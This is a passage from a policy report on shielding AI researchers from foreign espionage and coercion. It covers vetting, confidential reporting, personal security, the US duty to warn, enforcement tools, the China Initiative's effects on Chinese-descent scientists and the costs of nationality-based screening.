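Screening all 4,000 people every six months would take 8,000 reviews a year. RAND asks for screening this often only for people with access to weights or other sensitive systems. If its suggested groups of 20, 50 and 100 people did not overlap, screening them would take 340 reviews a year. The real number would be higher, because other employees also handle sensitive systems, but still far more manageable.

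### Shared vetting and confidential reporting

Gekker and colleagues want governments and companies to develop vetting adapted to people with access to sensitive AI capabilities. Under their proposals for closer cooperation, governments would also share classified threat intelligence and help pay for security that no company could justify commercially.

The FBI's checks on people who work with dangerous pathogens offer a possible template, because they do not involve a security clearance and most foreign nationals are eligible. A similar check for AI could cover a short list of jobs, such as those that let someone copy model weights. The government could search its own files and tell the employer only whether it objected.

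Such a scheme would mainly catch people the government already knew something about. Like other vetting, it would probably miss volunteers who had not yet acted and employees who were threatened after being vetted. Long delays would hurt companies in an industry where projects move quickly. The government would also gain influence over who could work at a private company, and a researcher rejected on secret evidence might have no way to respond to it. The scheme would need a right of appeal and a narrow definition of the posts it covered.

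Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers, and they disclose that several of the recommendations could expand its market. Independent reviewers examined the paper with this conflict of interest in mind. The conflict seems less of a concern for the recommendations on vetting than for those on testing and auditing, which Irregular sells.

Delaney and colleagues suggest making developers report on their insider controls in more detail. Whenever a company began using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, it would explain why this was safe. For insiders, it would cover three things:

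- what a malicious employee could do with the model that they could not do with public ones
- how the company checks staff, and how many people it has flagged as a concern
- how many people have each kind of access, including to versions without safety filters.

The report would also state whether staff learn to recognise coercion, and whether anyone who thinks a state is targeting them can report it confidentially. These questions are particularly valuable because they concern help that employees may need. The section on insiders would go to regulators in confidence, so that thieves could not use it as a guide.

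Delaney and colleagues concede that reports cannot replace safeguards and are useful only if regulators can judge them. Few regulators have much experience of espionage inside AI companies. The insider section also goes beyond both the state laws and current industry practice, so companies may decline to provide it. A confidential file listing every developer's defences would also be a target for theft.

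The number of people a company has flagged is also hard to interpret. Delaney and colleagues treat a low number as evidence of safety, provided that vetting is thorough and deterrence is strong, but a company can also get a low number by not looking very hard. A company with a good reporting culture may get a high number because frightened employees come forward. Regulators would learn more from the number of people who can copy the weights, since they could check it against the company's access records.

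## How can an individual researcher be protected?

An employer can make a researcher harder to find, surprise and isolate. It can do much less about a foreign government's power over her relatives, so it needs to decide in advance how to respond if the government uses that power.

The fullest public advice comes from NPSA, Britain's protective security authority, which wrote it for anyone at unusual risk, not specifically for AI researchers. Most of the measures are cheap enough to be worth taking even without trials showing that they work.

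### Who is most exposed

NPSA's *Guidance For Organisations* (2024) distinguishes the threat to a person from how vulnerable they are to it. Someone may be under threat if their job is contentious, they know something a state would badly want, or a state-backed organisation has already intimidated their friends or family. People are more vulnerable if they are a public face of the organisation, travel by predictable routes or visit places where the hostile state can operate freely. Employers can often make a person less vulnerable, even though they can seldom remove the threat.

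At an AI developer, an unknown engineer who can copy model weights and whose mother lives under an authoritarian government may need more help than a famous chief scientist.

The company should be careful how it finds such people. A list of employees with relatives in certain countries would treat them as suspects because of their origin, and would be very useful to any spy who stole it. It would be better to offer everyone with sensitive access a private conversation about their risks, and let them decide whether to mention their family. A promotion, a burst of publicity or a new international crisis would be a good reason to repeat the offer.

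### What AI companies tell their staff

OpenAI tells employees not to display its logo outside the office, to use screen filters on public transport and to wipe whiteboards after meetings, according to Mint. In one training scenario, a stranger with a child befriends an employee at a playground and turns out to be a spy. IANS reports that 2026 advice from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google includes avoiding strangers at industry events and not drinking alone in hotel bars.

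| Reported advice | What it helps to prevent | What it does not address |
|---|---|---|
| No company logo in public | Strangers picking out employees by sight | Names and photographs online |
| Screen filters | Other passengers reading a laptop | Overheard calls |
| Wiped whiteboards | Visitors or cleaners copying notes | A hidden recorder |
| Caution with strangers at events | Elicitation and the first steps of recruitment | Approaches through friends or former colleagues |
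| Not drinking alone in hotel bars | Careless talk and some romantic approaches | Approaches anywhere else |

These measures are sensible, but most of them protect the company's information more than the employee. A screen filter, for example, doesn't help a researcher who is worried about her father. NPSA gives far more attention to the employee's home, family and state of mind, and suggests psychological first aid and compassionate leave for people affected by a threat. The companies may offer more than journalists have described. The American Prospect found an Anthropic job advertisement for a specialist who would track threats to its employees, including "nation-state targeting of the AI sector".

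One reason OpenAI gives for wiping whiteboards is that kitchen or cleaning staff may have been compromised. The precaution is fair, but it could direct suspicion at the lowest-paid people in the building. The person since accused of hiding a recorder at OpenAI was an engineer, who denies the charge.

OpenAI also repeats its precautions often, sometimes over Slack. NPSA warns of "threat fatigue", in which people stop taking a danger seriously after hearing about it for months without coming to harm. It advises employers to listen to staff and to be clear about the few measures that everyone must follow. A short account of a real approach, with the name of the person to call, would probably help more than another reminder about logos.

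Briefings should also reach people outside the big companies. TechRadar's *Nation-state threats are targeting UK AI research* describes a British report that called for security training for research students as well as staff. Students also publish, travel and receive invitations, but they usually have no corporate security team to ask. CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, tells researchers in its guide that "if you are targeted, it is not your fault", and every briefing should include that sentence.

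### Personal details online

Academic success often depends on visibility, as CREST points out, so researchers can't disappear from the internet, but they can separate their professional lives from their private ones. They can keep their papers, talks and work email address public, and can usually take down their home address, personal phone number and the time of a regular run.

An employer can pay a service to find and remove these details, and should repeat the search because they tend to reappear. It should offer the same help to the researcher's household, since a partner's holiday photographs may reveal what the researcher has hidden. Some records will survive in official registers or existing copies, but making an address harder to find is worthwhile even if a determined intelligence service could still get it. NPSA's *Personal Safety and Security for High-Risk Individuals* (2024)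 treats an easily discovered address and predictable movements as signs of greater vulnerability, and the FBI says it found employees' home addresses in the belongings of the man accused of following Palantir staff.

### Travel and unexpected invitations

Before a trip, the researcher and her employer should agree who will know her itinerary, how often she will check in and what will happen if she doesn't. NPSA advises people at high risk to take only the devices they need, avoid public Wi-Fi and not rely on local security arrangements. ProtectUK, a British counterterrorism website, carries police advice to keep trip details off social media and avoid stopovers in high-risk countries.

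A clean device is a laptop or phone that holds only what the trip requires. The employer sets it up with a temporary account, then cancels the account and wipes or replaces the device when the traveller returns. If border officials copy the contents, they get a few slides and some recent emails. Blocking the researcher's access to sensitive systems from abroad also helps, because nobody can then force her to log in. Managers need to arrange this before anyone travels. Jisc's *Cyber-secure international travel*, written for British universities, argues that senior leaders should take responsibility for these risks instead of leaving them to the IT department.

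Some trips are too dangerous for a device policy to make safe. NPSA advises against foreign travel for people who are under sanctions or a direct threat, and asks them to think about their families' travel as well. A researcher visiting her country of birth may also face an exit ban or a demand from officials that she cannot safely refuse. Her employer can explain these risks and offer to pay for relatives to meet her somewhere else. Forbidding her to see a dying parent would probably just lead her colleagues to hide their travel plans.

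A researcher can check an unexpected invitation by contacting the supposed sender through a channel the invitation did not supply, such as the university's main phone number or a mutual colleague. That is roughly how one policy expert discovered that hackers were impersonating a former White House official. The check establishes only that the sender is real, and a real professor or a registered company may still be acting for a state. The researcher therefore also needs to ask who is paying and why they want her in particular.

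### The idea of not sending single men

Some companies have discussed not sending single male employees to conferences abroad, in case a foreign service tries to seduce them. Key4biz's *Le trappole sessuali nella Silicon Valley* and IANS both repeat this from the *New York Times*, but neither names the companies or reports that any adopted the idea.

A blanket ban would be a bad rule. Conferences help researchers find collaborators and build a reputation, so the men left at home would lose opportunities because of their sex and marital status. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based, forbids employers to discriminate on either ground, so the ban would be hard to defend there.

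The rule would also protect people poorly, because married people have affairs and women are approached too. In a story that OpenAI reportedly uses in its training, spies in Russia sent a blonde woman to an American diplomat's hotel room, then a redhead and finally a young man. A rule based on a guess about who is tempted would not deter recruiters who adapt like this. The Google engineer who reported a suspected honey trap met the woman in a New York gym, so a ban on conferences abroad would not have covered him. An employer could instead brief everyone who travels, send people in pairs where possible, and make it easy to mention an awkward encounter afterwards.

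### Security at home and at events

*The Blue Book*, a British guide to personal security that police advisers use, aims to deter intruders or delay them long enough for the occupant to react, because home security rarely makes an attack impossible. Good locks and lighting, a way to see who is at the door and a plan for calling the police all help. NPSA acknowledges that measures which intrude on private life may be unwelcome. The household should help to choose them, because a partner who dislikes a camera may well switch it off.

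At events, organisers can check who has registered and keep speakers' hotels off the programme. Speakers can take off their name badges when they leave and tell a colleague where they are going. Offices can also make it easier to meet outsiders safely. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI keeps private and public meeting rooms in separate areas with different access rules.

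The same precautions help against extremists with no connection to a state. The man accused of attacking Sam Altman's home in April 2026 was reportedly carrying the names and home addresses of AI executives, board members and investors. Writing in CTC Sentinel, a journal on terrorism, Yannick Veilleux-Lepage (2026) includes AI researchers among possible future targets and compares them with the computer scientists and geneticists to whom Theodore Kaczynski posted bombs. He offers a theoretical framework and does not predict how often such attacks will happen.

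### Relatives abroad

If a researcher's parents live abroad, her employer has no authority there, and clumsy help could harm them. A call from an American AI company might look like evidence of foreign contacts, so the researcher should normally speak to her family herself. She and her family can agree that they will tell her about any visit from officials, write down what the officials asked and promise nothing on her behalf.

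The employer can pay for a local lawyer chosen by the family, and for advice from an organisation that knows how the government involved behaves. It can also help relatives apply for visas, though this takes time and they may not want to leave. Publicity can protect a detained person, but it can also make officials less willing to back down. The family should decide whether to risk it, because they will bear the consequences.

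### The duty to warn in the United States

American intelligence agencies must sometimes tell people that someone plans to harm them. The principle is several decades old, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Agencies Have a “Duty to Warn” Endangered Persons* (2015). The obligation took its present form in July 2015 as Intelligence Community Directive 191, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Duty to Warn*.

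An agency has this duty to warn when it holds credible and specific information about an impending threat to kill, seriously injure or kidnap someone. The intended victim does not have to be American, and a threat against a workplace also counts. The agency may warn the people responsible for protecting the victim, such as a company's head of security.

A senior officer has to confirm that the information is good enough for a meaningful warning. A different one should decide whether to waive the duty, which an agency may do if:

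- the person already knows about the threat
- the person is at risk only because they are taking part in an armed conflict
- the agency reasonably believes that the person is a terrorist or is involved in violent crime
- a warning would unduly endanger American staff, sources or operations, or those of a foreign partner that supplied the information
- there is no reasonable way to reach the person.

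If none of these exceptions applies, agencies should settle any doubt in favour of warning the person.

The researcher then receives a statement that leaves out everything secret, including how the agency learned of the threat. Someone may deliver it in person or by another means she can verify. If she is in the United States, the agency first consults the FBI about how to tell her, unless the threat is too urgent to wait. The warning can be anonymous if that is the only way to protect the agency's sources. An anonymous warning that her life is in danger could easily look like intimidation, so she should report it to her employer and the police whether or not she believes it.

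A warning does not entitle a researcher to a bodyguard, a new home or a visa, and she cannot sue under the directive if the agency fails to warn her. Researchers abroad have even less protection. The directive mentions coordination with the CIA as well as the FBI, but neither can police a foreign city, and the local police may work for the government that is threatening the researcher. An Iranian scientist on an Israeli target list would in principle be owed a warning, but an American agency could withhold it by citing the danger to a partner's operations or the exception for armed conflict.

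The directive also does not cover most coercion. An injury counts as serious only if it carries a substantial risk of death or causes serious, permanent damage, and kidnapping must involve force or the threat of it. Cancelling a researcher's passport or prosecuting their brother meets neither definition. A RAND researcher writing in Defense One (2022) suggested extending the duty to non-violent threats such as cyberattacks and the theft of intellectual property. That could alert researchers much earlier, although agencies would have to send many more warnings and people might start to ignore them.

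Outsiders can hardly tell how well the system works. After Saudi agents killed the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in Istanbul in 2018, the US government said it had "no advance information" of the attack, according to Human Rights Watch (2020). Two press freedom groups asked for any records of a decision to warn him. The directive requires agencies to keep such records, but the agencies refused to confirm or deny that any existed. A federal appeals court upheld the refusal in August 2021, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Knight Institute and Committee to Protect Journalists v. CIA*.

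### Why people keep threats to themselves

A researcher under pressure often relies on her employer for her right to stay in the country as well as her salary. In the United States, someone on the common H-1B work visa who loses her job generally has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change her immigration status or leave. If she leaves, she may have to return to the country that is threatening her. Not reporting the threats can therefore seem safer to her, at least for the first few weeks.

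Mint reports that several Trump administration officials have described the employment of Chinese nationals at AI companies as a security weakness. A Chinese researcher may therefore fear that people will treat her report of a threat as proof that those officials were right. Even a supportive employer cannot promise that the government will renew her visa. Anthropic lists visa decisions affecting its employees among the risks to its business, according to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*.

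Monitoring can make this worse. Krouse reports in *How Google Spies on Its Employees* that Google staff can attract the corporate security team's attention by looking up the cost of health insurance for people leaving a job, or by taking screenshots while using encrypted messaging apps. A frightened employee might do both because she is thinking of resigning and wants to save a threatening message. If the security team questions her before she has spoken to anyone, she may conclude that it already suspects her.

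According to Constantin, Anthropic warned investors in its stock market listing documents that state-backed actors could pressure staff after they join. It has also hired people from American intelligence for roles that involve watching its own staff. People with that background may understand coercion very well, but the first person a threatened employee talks to should not also investigate staff.

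The employer should put its promises in writing before anyone needs them. It can guarantee that nobody who reports promptly and honestly will lose pay, grade or visa sponsorship as a result, and that any limit on their access will have a review date. It should also explain how it will treat someone who has already given something away. It cannot promise complete secrecy or immunity from prosecution. If it claims to, staff will stop trusting the policy when a case first goes to court.

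### A fictional case

Mara, a hypothetical researcher, works on model training at an AI company in California and holds a work visa. Her father lives in the country where she was born and has applied to renew his passport so he can visit her. A man who says he works for that country's interior ministry messages her that the application has become complicated, but would go more smoothly if she answered a few questions about her work.

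Mara does not answer the questions or argue with him. She keeps the message and goes in person the next morning to the company's confidential adviser, whose name she remembers from a briefing. The adviser asks whether anyone is in immediate danger, what the man wanted and whether she has told him anything. She admits that in January she described her team's size and structure to a "consultant" introduced by a family friend. The adviser thanks her for saying so and writes it down without commenting on whether she should have known better.

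That afternoon the company suspends her permission to copy model weights and moves her to a project that doesn't require it. Her pay and title stay the same. An immigration lawyer checks that the temporary work fits the terms of her visa, and the company schedules a review in 60 days. Her colleagues are told only that she has changed projects. The company explains in a letter that the change is for her protection and is not disciplinary.

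The company also pays for Mara to have her own lawyer, because its own lawyers represent the company. With her lawyer beside her, she tells the FBI what happened. Agents can compare the message with other cases, investigate anyone involved who is in the United States and advise her on what to do if the man writes again. They ask whether she would keep the conversation going so they can learn more about him. She says no because of the risk to her father, and her employer does not press her.

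Nobody in the room can make a foreign government issue a passport. An American consulate has no right to intervene for Mara's father because he is not an American citizen. The duty to warn does not apply either, because nobody has threatened violence. The company offers Mara paid leave and counselling, and offers her father a lawyer in his city. He declines because he thinks hiring one would attract attention.

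After agreeing the wording with her lawyer, Mara sends a single reply saying that she is not allowed to discuss her work. The man writes twice more, mentioning her father each time, and then stops. At the review in May, the company offers to restore her access under the same rule as everyone else on the project, which is that a second person must approve any copying of weights. She accepts but asks to wait until her father's application is settled.

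The passport arrives in October without an explanation. Mara never learns whether her refusal delayed it or whether the man had any influence over it. It might just as easily never have come, and the company could only have kept paying for lawyers and giving her time off.

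## What do governments do to deter, and who bears the cost?

It is much easier for governments to punish people who steal or pass on research than to punish the states that want it. An engineer in California can go to prison, but the intelligence officer who recruited him usually stays in his own country, where American authorities can't arrest him. Enforcement therefore falls mainly on individuals. In the United States, it has also affected many scientists of Chinese descent who were never accused of spying.

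### Whom each tool can reach

| Tool | Whom it can reach | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Economic espionage and trade-secret charges | People in the country, or in one that will extradite them | Suspects can leave, and intent is hard to prove |
| Foreign-agent charges | People secretly working for a foreign government | Prosecutors must prove the link to that government |
| Sanctions | Companies and officials who need American banks or suppliers | Little effect on anyone else |
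| Expulsion | Intelligence officers posing as diplomats | The other state can expel diplomats in return |
| Public attribution | Officers and front companies that depend on secrecy | The state can deny everything |
| Visa screening | Foreigners who have not yet arrived | Misses citizens and people recruited later |
| Advisories to industry | Likely targets | Punishes nobody and depends on people reading it |

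In the United States, economic espionage carries up to 15 years in prison. Ordinary theft of trade secrets and acting as an undeclared foreign agent each carry up to ten. Actual sentences can be far shorter, as Linwei Ding's was after a judge threw out his espionage convictions. Naturalised citizens may also lose their US citizenship, a penalty that people born American cannot face for the same crime. Razdan (2026) reports in *‘Lack of moral character’* that a couple convicted of stealing trade secrets for China lost theirs in 2026.

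Criminologists generally find that the likelihood of getting caught deters people more than the length of the sentence. That likelihood seems low in trade-secret cases. Stanford SCCEI's *Racial Profiling under the Economic Espionage Act* reports that researchers found only 253 cases under the Act between 1996 and 2021, or about ten a year nationwide. Some suspects also get away. Weibao Wang, a former Apple employee charged in 2023 with stealing the company's source code, left for China after a search of his home, so the case has not gone to trial.

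Prosecution best deters volunteers who consider the consequences. It cannot deter someone who believes a client is genuine, and a researcher trying to protect her parents may accept the risk of prison. Leniency for people who come forward may help more in such cases. In a speech, *Countering Nation-State Threats* (2022), Matthew Olsen, then head of the Justice Department's National Security Division, said that voluntarily correcting an omission in a grant disclosure would count against prosecuting the researcher. He did not extend this leniency to people who had handed over secrets under threat.

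A state loses little when one of its recruits goes to prison, because it can deny involvement and find another. Even when police catch one of its intelligence officers, the state may be able to get him back in a prisoner swap, as China did with Xu Yanjun.

The best evidence that pressure can change a state's behaviour concerns hacking. In 2014 the United States charged five Chinese military officers with stealing from American companies, and in 2015 it threatened sanctions. That September, the two countries agreed not to steal trade secrets online for commercial gain. The security company FireEye reported in 2016 that intrusions by groups it believed to be Chinese had fallen sharply since mid-2014. Pressure may not explain the whole fall, because China was also reorganising its armed forces and some hackers may have become harder to detect. None of the five officers has stood trial, so if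 the charges helped, they did so by making further penalties believable. By late 2018 a senior American official was accusing China of breaking the agreement.

Expulsions may affect how a state spies more than whether it does. In 2022 Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's domestic security service, MI5, said that European countries had expelled about 600 Russian officials that year, including more than 400 spies. He later said Russia was turning to criminals and other proxies to do its work. If the allegations against Igor D'iu are true, he was one such proxy. Amateurs are probably worse than trained officers at winning a scientist's trust, but they can still follow and frighten people.

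### What the United States has tried since 2023

The Justice and Commerce Departments set up the Disruptive Technology Strike Force in February 2023 to keep advanced technology from hostile governments. The strike force did more to stop shipments than to protect researchers from recruiters. Of its first 14 criminal cases, listed in the Department of Justice's *FACT SHEET* (2024), only three accused former employees of taking their companies' secrets, and most of the others were about smuggling chips and other equipment. Seven of the cases involved Russia, four China and three Iran.

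The strike force had brought criminal charges in 25 cases by the end of 2024, according to a *New York Times* report relayed by IANS. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Enforcement Releases 2024 Year in Review* (2025) gives the total as 26. Six people told the newspaper that the Trump administration later disbanded the strike force. A White House official replied that the administration had taken "a series of enforcement, counterintelligence and policy actions" to protect American technology. According to Key4biz, the White House also claimed a 42 per cent rise in counterintelligence arrests in 2025 but did not answer questions about the disbanding.

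Some of the strike force's work has continued without it. In March 2026 prosecutors announced that they had charged three people with conspiring to send servers containing American AI technology to China, according to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

The rise in arrests is hard to interpret because counterintelligence investigations can take years, so an arrest in 2025 may reflect work that began long before. In NPR's *As Trump focuses the FBI on immigration, counterintelligence is falling behind* (2026), Emily Harding, a former CIA analyst, says she would rather know how many networks investigators had exposed and how many people had left the country as a result. The article's five anonymous sources said that many FBI field offices had filled only 50 to 60 per cent of their counterintelligence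 posts because managers had moved agents to immigration and violent crime. The FBI called this false and said its counterintelligence task forces had grown to more than 1,500 people, a figure that includes staff from other agencies and local police.

Both accounts could be partly true if the bureau has more people on joint task forces but fewer specialists of its own. A shortage of specialists would matter to a threatened researcher because the agent who takes her call needs time to investigate and some knowledge of the country involved.

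The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026) is aimed more at prevention. It directs the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the director of national intelligence and the National Security Agency to develop partnerships with willing AI companies within 120 days. The partnerships may include sharing threat intelligence, testing defences together, improving data-centre security and helping to vet staff. Help with vetting could be valuable because companies cannot search intelligence files themselves.

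However, "may include" does not oblige an agency to provide any of this. The memorandum does not explain what a check would cover, whether foreign nationals could pass it or how a rejected employee could appeal. It also makes no provision for employees under threat, and it does not name the FBI, which would normally investigate a threat, among the agencies that lead the partnerships.

The Justice Department announced a Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November 2026. It will coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI, recommend priorities and write guidance for prosecutors, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. The memorandum creating the task force dates from 13 October, so the *New York Times* reports of the Nvidia allegations cannot have prompted the decision. Key4biz notes that the first of those reports appeared a week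 before the announcement.

The Justice Department's AI task force does not directly replace the strike force. ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* lists the FBI and the National Security Division as members, but not the Commerce Department, which enforces most export controls. The task force also covers fraud and other misuse of AI. One of its leaders said the Justice Department would use its legal tools as a deterrent, but it is too early to know whether this will lead to more cases against people who steal AI secrets.

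### Britain's approach

The National Security Act 2023 replaced most of Britain's old espionage law, but the old law still applied to two men charged with spying for China, who denied it. Prosecutors dropped the case in September 2025, saying the government had not given them the evidence they needed that China had been a threat to national security. The new Act requires no such evidence. Under it, a person can receive up to 14 years in prison for taking a trade secret on behalf of a foreign power if they knew, or should reasonably have known, whom they were working for.

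This makes it easier to convict someone who ignored obvious signs that a client was a front. It would probably have made little difference in a case like Ding's, because nobody showed that a government had asked him for anything.

Britain also screens many foreign researchers before they arrive. Postgraduates and researchers from most countries need a certificate to work in certain sensitive subjects, though citizens of the EU, the United States and several other allies are exempt. *The Guardian* reported in 2023 that the government had refused 1,104 applications in 2022, up from 13 in 2016. McCallum said in 2022 that tighter rules had led more than 50 students linked to China's armed forces to leave. The reasons for individual refusals are not public, so outsiders cannot tell how many were justified.

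British universities can take doubts about a foreign partner to a government advice team, which does not carry out criminal investigations. Academics may be more willing to mention an awkward contract to an adviser than to a police officer. MI5 also publicises recruiters' methods. In 2023 it said Chinese agents had approached more than 20,000 people in Britain through professional networking sites.

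### Paying weapons scientists to do civilian work

After the Soviet Union collapsed, many of its weapons scientists earned very little, and other governments wanted their skills. In 1992 Russian authorities stopped about 60 missile specialists and relatives at a Moscow airport on their way to North Korea. Western countries and Japan responded by joining Russia in founding the International Science and Technology Center, which opened in Moscow in 1994. A sister centre in Kyiv followed. Both paid weapons scientists for civilian research, and much of the money went directly to them, tax-free.

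By about 2010 the Moscow centre had spent more than $800 million on projects involving over 70,000 people, or roughly $11,000 per person, including equipment. Russia then decided to leave, and the centre moved to Kazakhstan.

The best evidence that the payments worked comes from a survey of 602 Russian physicists, chemists and biologists that Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber published in 2005. About a fifth said they would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq, and scientists with Western grants were significantly less likely to say so. But the grants were not assigned at random, so the scientists who won them may already have had better prospects or warmer feelings towards the West. Scientists who would consider a job abroad also might not take one.

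Government auditors were more critical. In 2001 the GAO found that most scientists worked on the centres' projects only part-time and that American officials could not monitor their other work, which could include weapons research at their own institutes. In 2007 the GAO examined a related Energy Department programme and found that more than half the people paid in the projects it reviewed had never claimed any experience with weapons of mass destruction. Some Russian institutes were using the money to recruit and keep younger staff, so a programme meant to disperse Soviet weapons expertise was also helping those institutes survive.

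The programmes probably gave some scientists a good reason to stay in their own countries, although nobody can say how many would otherwise have left. Similar programmes would offer less to well-paid staff at AI companies, but they might suit academics whose funding is about to run out, particularly if those academics could apply for a short grant without moving abroad or accepting money from a source they distrust.

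### The China Initiative

In November 2018 the US Justice Department launched the China Initiative to counter economic espionage and trade secret theft for China's benefit. The initiative also aimed to pursue "non-traditional collectors", such as university researchers who passed technology to China, and to warn universities about the danger.

The department never published a complete list of cases. In December 2021 journalists at *MIT Technology Review* compiled one, with 77 cases and 148 individual defendants:

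- about 130 of the defendants were of Chinese heritage
- 40 had pleaded guilty or been convicted, while many others were abroad or awaiting trial
- 19 of the cases included charges under the Economic Espionage Act
- 23 cases concerned research integrity, usually a failure to disclose ties to China.

The research-integrity cases went badly for prosecutors. They charged Gang Chen, an MIT engineer, with wire fraud, failing to report a foreign bank account and making a false statement, as Yu (2024) describes in *Criminalizing China to Criminalizing the Chinese*. They dropped the charges after 371 days. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineer in Tennessee, in September 2021 because prosecutors had not shown that he meant to deceive NASA. In 2024, an appeals court threw out the last remaining conviction of Franklin Tao, a chemical engineer in Kansas. The best-known exception is the conviction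 of Charles Lieber, who is not of Chinese descent.

Concern about bias began before the initiative. *Prosecuting Chinese “Spies”*, a legal study, used defendants' names to estimate their ethnicity and found that the share of people of Chinese descent among those charged under the Economic Espionage Act rose from 17 per cent in 1997–2009 to 52 per cent afterwards. This rise alone does not prove bias, because more of the crimes may have involved China. Conviction rates are a better test, since weaker cases should fail more often. According to MIT Technology Review, a later study for the Committee of 100, an association of prominent Chinese Americans, found that people of Chinese heritage were more likely than others to be charged but significantly less likely to be convicted. Some of the gap in convictions could be because defendants left the country before trial.

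The same study found that just under half of defendants between 1996 and 2020 were accused of stealing secrets to benefit China. The Justice Department had said in 2020 that about 80 per cent of its economic espionage prosecutions alleged a benefit to the Chinese state. The department's figure covers only the offence that requires a foreign government to benefit, while the study's includes ordinary trade-secret theft, so the higher figure makes China's share of all such theft look larger than it was.

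Defenders of the initiative cite the scale of Chinese espionage. Christopher Wray, then FBI director, said in 2022 that the bureau had more than 2,000 investigations into Chinese efforts to steal information or technology and opened a new one about every 12 hours. The initiative also included serious cases, such as Xu Yanjun's. But an open investigation does not prove a crime, and Xu's case did not justify prosecuting professors over grant forms.

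Olsen ended the initiative in February 2022. He maintained that the department had acted on genuine security concerns, but accepted that grouping cases by country had created a harmful perception that the department applied a lower standard to people with ties to China. He also acknowledged complaints that the grant cases were frightening scientists. His division would now supervise research cases closely, weigh intent and any real connection with national security, and consider civil or administrative remedies instead of prosecution.

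In 2025 a House committee voted 34 to 28 to tell the Justice Department to bring back the China Initiative's policies. Tom Cole, a Republican, argued that this was needed to counter Chinese theft of technology. *House drops effort to revive China Initiative* (Samson, 2026) reports that lawmakers removed the instruction in January 2026, after 82 groups backed a letter opposing it.

Some lawyers think the China Initiative has resumed under no official name. Robert Fisher, a former federal prosecutor, told a panel in June 2026 that scrutiny of researchers linked to China had risen sharply, though most investigations had not led to charges. Another lawyer said the authorities were relying more on civil enforcement, according to NextShark's *Trump’s crackdown on Chinese researchers is China Initiative 2.0, lawyers say*.

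The criminal cases that remain have often involved young researchers on temporary visas. UDN's *美重啟中國計畫*, summarising reports in *Science* and *The Chronicle of Higher Education*, says the government deported four Chinese postdoctoral researchers after convictions over biological materials. In one case prosecutors called a wheat fungus a potential weapon of agricultural terrorism, while plant scientists said the strain was already widespread in the United States. Officials say strict enforcement protects American farming and national security. The researchers broke the law, but deportation ended their American careers over materials that many biologists consider routine.

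### Fear among scientists

Two large surveys tried to measure how enforcement affected scientists of Chinese descent. In the summer of 2021, the University of Arizona and the Committee of 100 questioned 1,949 academics and graduate students at leading American universities, including scientists of other backgrounds for comparison.

| Experience reported | Scientists of Chinese descent | Other scientists |
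|---|---|---|
| Considerable fear or anxiety about US government surveillance | 51% | 12% |
| Feeling racially profiled by the US government | 42% | 9% |
| More difficulty getting research funding because of race, ethnicity or country of origin | 38% | 14% |

In a 2023 article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Yu Xie and colleagues analysed survey responses from 1,304 academics of Chinese descent. The Asian American Scholar Forum, an advocacy group, conducted the survey between December 2021 and March 2022. Of those who answered, 72 per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers, 42 per cent were afraid to conduct research and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the United States. Among those who had received federal grants, 45 per cent wanted to avoid applying for more.

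Neither survey used a random sample, and scientists who felt threatened may have been more likely to respond. This could inflate the percentages, but it is less likely to explain the whole gap between the two groups in the first survey. Both surveys also took place during the pandemic, when attacks on Asian Americans had increased, so the initiative was not the only possible source of fear.

Departures are even harder to attribute to one cause. Samson reports that the number of Chinese-born scientists leaving the United States each year rose from 900 in 2010 to more than 2,600 in 2021. Part of that rise came before the initiative, while Chinese universities were improving and offering better jobs.

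Many scientists were harmed without ever going to court. From 2018 the National Institutes of Health, which funds most American medical research, asked universities to investigate scientists over foreign ties. *Science* reported in 2023 that 103 of the 246 scientists involved had lost their jobs, and that most of them were Asian. Some had hidden second salaries or laboratories in China, but employers could dismiss others without proving misconduct in court. The harm extended well beyond the people under investigation. Ruixue Jia and colleagues studied more than 113,000 scientists and found that, after the investigations began, American researchers who had worked with colleagues in China became less productive than those with partners in other countries.

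### Nationality as a test of risk

Chinese-born researchers do much of the work at American AI companies. MacroPolo, a research group that tracked AI talent, studied researchers who had papers accepted by a leading conference in 2022. Of those in the top fifth who worked at American institutions, 38 per cent had taken their first degree in China and 37 per cent in the United States, though where someone studied is only a rough guide to where they were born. According to Mint, some Trump administration officials regard employing Chinese nationals as a security weakness and allege that some of these employees share secrets with Beijing.

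Governments can reasonably argue for considering nationality. China's intelligence law requires citizens to assist the state's intelligence work, and the government can put pressure on citizens abroad through relatives who still live in China. Nationality is also quick to check, while a proper assessment of someone's circumstances may take months. Governments already use it to decide who can hold a security clearance, and Britain uses it to decide who needs a certificate to do research there. In 2025 NASA barred Chinese citizens with US visas from its facilities and networks.

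But nationality is a poor measure of the pressure someone faces. A Chinese citizen whose close family has moved to California may be harder to coerce than an American with a parent in Shanghai. A ban on Chinese citizens would also have missed every spy in the Pentagon study of 209 Americans, and would do nothing about recruitment by Russia or Saudi Arabia. Recruiters could look for people the ban does not cover.

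A ban that applied to current staff could also help China acquire the knowledge it was meant to protect. Suppose an AI company has 500 researchers and has to dismiss the 190 (38 per cent) who are Chinese citizens. If one in five of those dismissed then took a job in China, 38 people would take years of experience and knowledge of some unpublished methods there. Most might otherwise have stayed. The Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, found that 87 of 100 leading Chinese AI researchers working at American institutions in 2019 were still in the United States six years later.

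Even a proposed ban may make Chinese researchers less willing to report threats from home.

A fairer test would cover what someone can copy or change, what outside work they have concealed and whether anyone has tried to pressure them. It would apply equally to an American engineer with an undeclared client and to a Chinese colleague with family in Shanghai. This takes more effort than checking a passport, but only people with the most sensitive access need a thorough review.
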